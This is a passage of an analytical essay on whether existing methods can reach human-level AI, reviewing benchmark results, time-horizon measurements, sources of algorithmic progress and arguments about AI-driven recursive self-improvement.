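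Autonomous action matters a lot in OpenAI's charter. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition also excludes this, and it's unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could perhaps score 100 and still need a person to give it every task.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. A model that can't form lasting memories can still work on a large program if somebody puts all the code into its context window each time. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. An observer who sees only the finished work may wrongly conclude that the model can form lasting memories.

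Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that if a test is well made, nobody should add a rule about how engineers have to build a system that passes it. That is reasonable when the question is whether a crude AGI exists. But premise 3 is about whether the method can go further, and for that it matters a great deal how the system passed.

### Strange intelligence

A total out of 100 makes sense only if different abilities can sensibly be added together. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that they can't. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, which is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weigh one against another. They argue that for any formula that ranks systems, there is an equally plausible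 one that gives a very different result.

With the scores in the table, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 32% if storing memories counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any human would make. For example, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. So neither a bizarre failure nor a brilliant score on one kind of test is enough to show whether a system is generally intelligent.

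On this view, even the word "crude" is a little misleading, because it suggests a low place on a single scale that runs through human level to superintelligence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing software exploits, so it is hardly crude at that task. If there is no single scale, engineers have no single gap to close, and premise 3 becomes a separate claim about each ability. Known methods might be enough for one ability and useless for another. A system could also become dangerous in some respects without ever resembling a person.

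The best reply is that abilities may rise together in practice, even if nothing guarantees it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that many AI capabilities closely track the computing power used in pretraining. A single number would then be a useful summary, however arbitrary its weights. But it would not show exceptions such as long-term memory, which stayed at zero while mathematics went from four to ten.

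### How much the label supports

The models of 2026 fairly clearly qualify as a crude AGI if that only means a system that handles many unrelated kinds of task, even unevenly or unreliably. Deutsch would disagree, because he thinks a real AGI has to create explanations. But most of the argument about Astra was over whether something this uneven should be called AGI.

The consultancy Forrester thinks the systems of 2026 are a crude AGI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus, a critic of this view, helped to write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. This complaint has some merit. But the easier it is to count as a crude AGI, the less we can infer from the existence of one about what comes next.

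Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that developers often tune a model closely to the questions on a law or medical exam, so it can pass without being fit to practise. Two systems could get the same high score on a thousand tasks even if one had learned a general way of picking up new tasks and the other had been coached separately for each. Both would get the same label, but more training might take the first far beyond the tests, while the second would need new coaching for every new task.

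Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose again that you start with a probability of 0.3 that no hidden obstacle lies ahead. Under a lenient standard, researchers might have a 0.95 chance of building a system that qualifies if there is no obstacle, and a 0.8 chance if there is one. Their success would raise your probability only to about 0.34. Under a standard that requires every human ability, those chances might be 0.3 and 0.02, and success would raise your probability to about 0.87. But nobody has shown that any system meets the strict standard, and with these numbers the lack of success so far lowers your probability to about 0.23.

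So it's a mistake to use the lenient standard to show that AGI has arrived and then reason as if a system had met the strict one. Someone who says "AGI is here, so the hard part is over" makes this mistake if they call a chatbot AGI because it can attempt almost anything, then assume it has everything a human mind has.

Marcus's reaction to Astra shows how much people can still dispute after accepting that a system is impressive. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum user called gleem quotes him as writing that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus also felt vindicated, because he thought that Astra built and used symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly, in some of its best work. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs them. If he's right, the improvement came partly from an idea that he says others had met with exceptional hostility,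 and not just from more computing power.

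## What happened to the obstacles that were called conceptual

Critics of premise 3 have named things that known methods supposedly can't do, and some of those claims are now old enough to check. If developers closed a gap with more computing power, better software or many small inventions, that supports the premise, but if closing it took a new principle, that counts against the premise.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

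Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that stored knowledge would be little help. In the first two versions of the test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as sliding every shape until it hits a wall. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule.

Making models bigger barely raised scores on the first version. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024 after an enormous increase in training. Chollet was right for those four years that more training of the same kind wouldn't close the gap. In December 2024, o3 mostly closed it by scoring about 76%, after OpenAI had trained it differently, to reason at length.

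His next version, ARC-AGI-2, has puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule depends on its context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. AI scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to more than 50% that December and 92.5% in July 2026.

As far as outsiders can tell, the main changes over those 14 months were more and better reinforcement learning and more time for the models to reason before answering. Longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra did much better than earlier models on both sets of grid puzzles even when it was stopped from writing out any reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published its training methods. On its launch page for Astra, the company credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, any of which could include an idea unknown outside the company.

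### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with unfamiliar games. Its score depends on finishing the levels and on how few actions a player needs compared with people. On the same games, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

OpenAI had already found that the harness mattered when it investigated why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

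OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways on games that it keeps private, at six levels of reasoning effort.

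| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the new model raised the score by about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The memory features added another 37 points.

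In the bottom row, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with the effort set to none. This is odd if Astra really does little private reasoning at that setting, because the software would have little reasoning to keep. Most of the gain may come from having a complete summary of the game so far, but this is a guess, since ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

A supporter of premise 3 can say that the model lacked memory and that ordinary software supplied it. The fix was to keep the model's notes instead of deleting them, which required no new theory of learning.

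A critic can reply that a closed puzzle is a poor test of memory, because Astra only has to remember the events of a single game. Its parameters don't change as it plays, and ARC Prize didn't measure whether playing one game made it any better at the next. A summary that works for one game might fail for someone's first year in a job, when it isn't obvious which of thousands of details will matter later.

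I think the software clearly fixed memory within a task, and the test can't tell us about memory that has to last between tasks.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep one advantage, learning a game in fewer actions. But with the memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan several moves ahead. LeCun had said machines need a world model to plan in this way. Astra's world models were text and described very small worlds, but there is no public sign that anyone built a special component to produce them.

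### Long tasks

LeCun also argued that small errors would build up until long answers failed. The best-known evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then has AI agents attempt them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can run.

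To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives example horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

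A tenfold increase on this scale is harder at some points than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't explain away the growth since then.

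The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to be reliable. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. These values correspond to h = 16 and b = 1 in the formula, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at just under ten minutes. This is only an extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks.

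At a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Values above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few hard enough tasks. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Lee reports that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also suggests that correcting errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though both numbers are very uncertain. These corrections would shrink the fourfold gap for Mythos Preview to a little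 over twofold.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

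Time horizons also vary by kind of work. METR (2026) found they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. So the gap on long tasks has narrowed a great deal where a computer can check the result, and much less elsewhere. The known causes are better training, longer reasoning and better harnesses, none of which was obviously a new principle.

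### Advanced mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of exceptionally hard problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. Each has a definite answer, which the model submits as a short program so that another program can check it. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and in September OpenAI reported 98% for Astra.

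The set of problems changed between the last two scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 problems in this tier and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of those are public, so Astra's 98% presumably means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones.

Wrong answers in the test's key probably made the old scores too low, but the correction can't account for most of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, solving 18 of 48 problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and it had failed every one, it would have solved 18 of the other 29, or 62%.

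OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the old problems and their solutions, which is an obvious reason for suspicion, but this access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

This gap has closed for problems that have a known answer and take an expert hours or days, but not for open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra 68 unsolved conjectures with a budget of $300 per conjecture, and it scored 3%.

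### Learning that lasts

There is much less evidence about continual learning, because most tests don't measure it. METR runs each task six times independently, so an agent that can't learn from earlier attempts doesn't score lower for it. FrontierMath also treats each problem separately. Models could therefore have made their large gains on these tests without getting any better at retaining new skills.

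METR's choice of human comparison makes the gap even harder to see. It compares agents with people who have the right skills but are new to the project, rather than with employees who have worked on it for years. Naam looked at real tasks inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google. These lengths are 33 and 41 times shorter than those he gets by extrapolating METR's results.

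Part of that difference comes from whose times are used to measure the tasks. Naam notes that an expert in a particular area may finish up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so the same piece of work would count as a much shorter task. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. But the experts are faster largely because they have learned on the job, which a model with frozen parameters can't do. Developers can give the model notes to read, but nobody has shown how well notes can replace that learning.

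Learning from few examples is a separate dispute. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more data-efficient over the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. O'Neill accepts that people need about a millionth as much data as models, but replies that this is "measuring the wrong loop".

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence of progress in reducing how much experience a trained model needs to learn something new, at least in small games. They are not evidence about how much data developers need to train a model, since OpenAI may have used a vast amount to produce one that learns games quickly.

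Developers may also be able to manage without efficient training. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow progress without stopping it. If that's right, inefficient learning makes the engineering path more expensive but doesn't block it. Inefficient learning could still be a serious obstacle in work where examples are scarce because nobody has done it before.

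### Where past progress came from

Researchers can't tell from test scores how much of an improvement came from a new idea and how much from more computing power. They try to separate the two by estimating how much more computing power an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method needs ten times as much, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To investigate which changes were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much efficiency it lost. Most of the improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together produced a gain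 of only 7.9 times because some of them overlapped.

They found a much larger effect when they compared whole architectures at different scales. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer replaced it and lets each piece of text draw directly on all the earlier ones. It needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale.

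Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72%, the better balance 16%, and everything else about 12%.

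Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like steady invention was one large invention whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. They conclude that future gains may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

But their biggest models had only about 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computing power and largely left out better data and later stages of training. The researchers themselves warn that the result is sensitive to how well the LSTM scales.

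Counting only new model designs may leave out a large contribution from better data. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and the newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. The comparison starts after the transformer arrived, so it doesn't contradict the large share of progress credited to the transformer. It suggests that since then, collecting and filtering text has improved efficiency more than changing the design has. That data work is mostly engineering and small inventions. However, the models tested were small, and the researchers note that new designs may matter chiefly because they make very large training runs possible.

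### Was reasoning training a new idea?

Both studies leave out reinforcement learning for reasoning, which probably did the most to close the gaps in puzzles, mathematics and long software tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that it improved results on some mathematics and science tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, with a plausible range from 1 to 100 times. About half of the improvement came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little benefit.

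Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its general index of the best models rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models appeared at roughly the time of the change, which is consistent with their having a large effect.

There is a good case that this was not a conceptual advance. Reinforcement learning was decades old, researchers already knew that models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, and automatic marking of answers was not new either. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, adds that the method started to work partly because scaling up pretraining had made models good enough to get some answers right. A weaker model would have earned no rewards to learn from.

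But somebody still had to find a recipe that worked, and nobody in 2022 could have predicted its results from a scaling law. Epoch AI calls it a major algorithmic innovation. "Incremental invention" seems the best description, because the recipe combined known principles and it was hard to forecast that the combination would succeed. A critic could still reasonably call it a new idea.

If reasoning training was a conceptual advance, progress on all three gaps depended heavily on one, and the critics were right that something was missing. If it was an incremental invention, none of the three gaps clearly needed a new principle, although secret methods could change that conclusion.

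Gundlach and colleagues cite a ten-millionfold increase in raw computing power over about a decade. The table combines this figure with their estimates and Epoch AI's factor of ten to calculate roughly how much of past progress is in question. It again divides the credit in proportion to the logarithms.

| Source of progress | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 10,000,000 | 61% |
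| The transformer | 352 | 22% |
| Reasoning training | 10 | 9% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 5% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 4% |

The share from conceptual advances is 31% if both the transformer and reasoning training count, 22% if only the transformer does, and zero if neither does. Whether the transformer counts is also debatable, since it relied on attention, a mechanism researchers had already used alongside older networks. The estimates cover different periods and kinds of test and leave out most of the gains from better data, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

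Even a small share can be essential. LSTMs process text in sequence, which makes it hard to spread their training across thousands of chips. Without the transformer, developers might not have been able to use much of that extra computing power. Someone who claimed in 2016 that known methods were enough, meaning just bigger LSTMs, would probably have been wrong.

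## Whether AI could find the missing ideas itself

Even if the critics of premise 3 are right that human-level AI needs a new idea that more computing power and better tools won't supply, a person might not have to think of it. Current systems can write code, run experiments and search the literature, so a crude AGI might find the idea, or at least help people find it sooner. People could then reach the missing idea indirectly, by building better versions of the crude AGI. Premise 3 would be false as most people mean it, because a new principle was needed, but people would have needed to do only the engineering.

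### From Good to Chalmers

This argument is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out that condition when he quotes the passage, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

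Good's argument starts with a machine already far above human level. He wrote that designing it would require people to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He therefore expected people to supply the new ideas first and machines to take over afterwards, so his argument doesn't show that a crude AGI could find the missing ideas itself.

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into his amplification premise: if AI more intelligent than any human exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, unless something like a war or a ban prevents it. His extension premise covers the earlier step, from human-level AI to AI beyond any human. Amplification depends on the proportionality thesis. If that thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that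 the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

Chalmers gave the Gödel machine as an example of how the process need not start at human level. This is a theoretical design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change would help, but nobody had built one.

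*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) supports the point about the starting level. Its model compares how strongly AI speeds up AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder, and combines the two in a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Reaching that threshold depends on the whole research process and need not require any particular level of capability, so a crude system could be enough to reach it if it helped with the right part of the work. The paper also warns that rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

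### When the gains shrink

The obvious objection to the proportionality thesis is that returns may diminish. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. The gains never reach zero, but they compound to a total improvement of only about 21%.

The table compares this with a steady 10% gain and with a case in between, where the gain is 10% divided by the generation number.

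| Gain in each generation | Total after 10 generations | Total after 49 generations | Generations needed for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%... | 2.6 times | 107 times | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... | 1.33 times | 1.55 times | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Never |

The total in the middle row has no upper limit, but that makes no practical difference because nobody will ever see 60 billion billion generations. Showing that self-improvement has no ceiling therefore establishes very little about what it will achieve.

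The length of each generation also matters. At six months each, 49 generations take over 24 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells a much faster scenario by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But designing, training and testing a new system takes some minimum time. If that minimum is fixed, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite by a certain date. It can still grow faster than exponentially, and that would be reason enough for concern.

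McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit, as in the bottom row. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because he counts a machine as the next generation only if it improves on its creator by at least some fixed amount. This answers McDermott's formal point but leaves open whether there will always be such a next generation.

Chalmers suggests that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. So a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%.

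In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes two good objections to this. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is poor evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Using him as an example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything. These objections leave the proportionality thesis with hardly any evidence, though they don't refute it. They also apply to language models, since a model can get better at law exams without getting better at inventing training methods.

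### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad argues more broadly against a sustained explosion that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones left are deeper and more cautious. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that using machines as researchers won't help, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

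He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026.

His example of computer chips is the most relevant to AI, but it supports his conclusion less than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, while chip capacity kept doubling about every two years. That is about 21 doublings, so each one needed roughly 14% more research effort than the last. Human researchers kept up only because companies hired many more of them.

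Now suppose, as Solomonoff did, that the researchers are programs, and that each doubling of computing speed lets them do research twice as fast. Each doubling takes 14% more research than the one before, but only about 57% as long, so progress speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Diminishing returns stop an explosion only if the amount of research needed grows faster than the programs' research speed.

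This calculation treats thinking as the only thing chip research needs, which is obviously false. Thorstad can answer it with his point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. Researchers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for somebody to mine the materials and build the factory. His case therefore depends much more on bottlenecks than on ideas getting harder to find.

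Another problem is that his evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains depends on how the gains are measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating, while its odds against the same opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Neither scale is the correct one. Chalmers faces the same difficulty and admits that an argument for explosive growth on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

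*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought, separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version has considerably better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. This seems to be the best reply to Thorstad. It works even better for the argument about missing ideas, which doesn't need an intelligence explosion. If human-level AI is one idea away, AI only has to find that idea. Thorstad himself writes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

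### How much AI research AI already does

Models have become good at repeating research that people have already done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic reasonably calls this ability a prerequisite for original research, but it doesn't show that a model can think of a new experiment.

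In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact number may be off, but only a very large error could explain the whole rise. However, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

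These findings are compatible. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, faster coding has already made human code review the next bottleneck at Anthropic.

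OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have what it would call an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that needs help with most half-day tasks can still save people a lot of time, but choosing the question and noticing when the work has gone wrong are large parts of research.

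Kirgis and colleagues tested those parts more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

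Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on approaches different from their own. Still, critics of premise 3 would expect this pattern, because the agents could carry out research but their work didn't satisfy the people who understood the question best.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of how strongly AI now speeds up its own development. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

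In their basic model, better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself only if

(direct effect of better algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

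As an invented example, suppose that the direct effect is 0.5, that a 1% better algorithm makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.6%. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Each round of improvement helps the next, but because the total is below 1, growth gradually slows. If more capable AI became twice as helpful, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. A fairly modest change in how useful AI is to researchers can therefore determine whether growth slows or speeds up in the long run.

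Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If the gains compound, 9% a point would make research about 3.6 times as productive after a year, short of the roughly 8 times needed for the loop to sustain itself.

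Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding about pace, probably because the figure rests on engineers' reports. People who write code several times faster don't make discoveries several times faster if they have to wait for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their estimate is rough and that both the data and the model are uncertain, but they say the feedback seems to be getting stronger. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they reject Good's "unquestionably" because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent an explosion even after AI can do all the research.

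Falling short of the threshold is only weak evidence that AI couldn't find a single missing idea. The threshold is defined for constant staff and computing power, but the companies are increasing both. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still bring a discovery forward by several years.

Another worry that comes out of the model is that AI may improve only in "narrow" ways. It could get very good at making existing training methods more efficient without getting better at other kinds of work, or even at other kinds of AI research. Chalmers had described the same possibility, in which programming ability grows explosively but the abilities people care about don't. An AI that made training a hundred times cheaper would be extremely valuable, but it might still be no closer to finding the missing principle.

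### Original mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for new ideas from AI, because a computer can often check them. Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős by solving two of the 68 open conjectures, both of which mathematicians had failed to solve. The success rate was low, but the attempt was inexpensive, with a total budget of $20,400, or about $10,000 per conjecture solved.

In October 2026 OpenAI published far more results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a proof, for one special class of geometric objects, of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also reported OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

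The manuscripts therefore need sorting by how thoroughly they have been checked. A Lean proof is nearly certain to be valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Specialists have to read the others, which is a lot of work with hundreds of manuscripts. We also can't calculate a success rate from the 722 successes without knowing how many problems the model tried. The count doesn't contradict the score of two out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős, where somebody else chose the problems, fixed the budget and tested a different model.

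Even so, AI can now do more than repeat what people already know. A correct proof of an open conjecture is new knowledge, even if a person posed the conjecture.

### From a stated problem to a new principle

When a conjecture is open, somebody has already written down exactly what needs to be proved, but nobody has done this for the missing principle of intelligence, if there is one. An AI's ability to prove conjectures might therefore be poor evidence that it could find that principle.

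The history of mathematics shows that solving a stated problem may or may not produce new insight. Around 1830 Évariste Galois was trying to determine which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula using roots. To do so he developed the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists now use in unrelated problems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that it didn't help them understand why the result was true.

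Both problems had a clear target, but only one of the solutions produced a major new concept. So we can't judge whether a model can find new principles by counting the conjectures it has solved. A better test is whether other people use an idea from one of its proofs elsewhere. Lean can't check that, and it usually takes years to find out.

AI research has an advantage over physics or philosophy here, because a new principle of learning should eventually produce a better score. The inventors of the transformer were trying to translate text more accurately and train their models faster, and they could measure both. An AI system could similarly propose thousands of changes to a training method, test each on a small model and keep the best, without having to know in advance what it was looking for.

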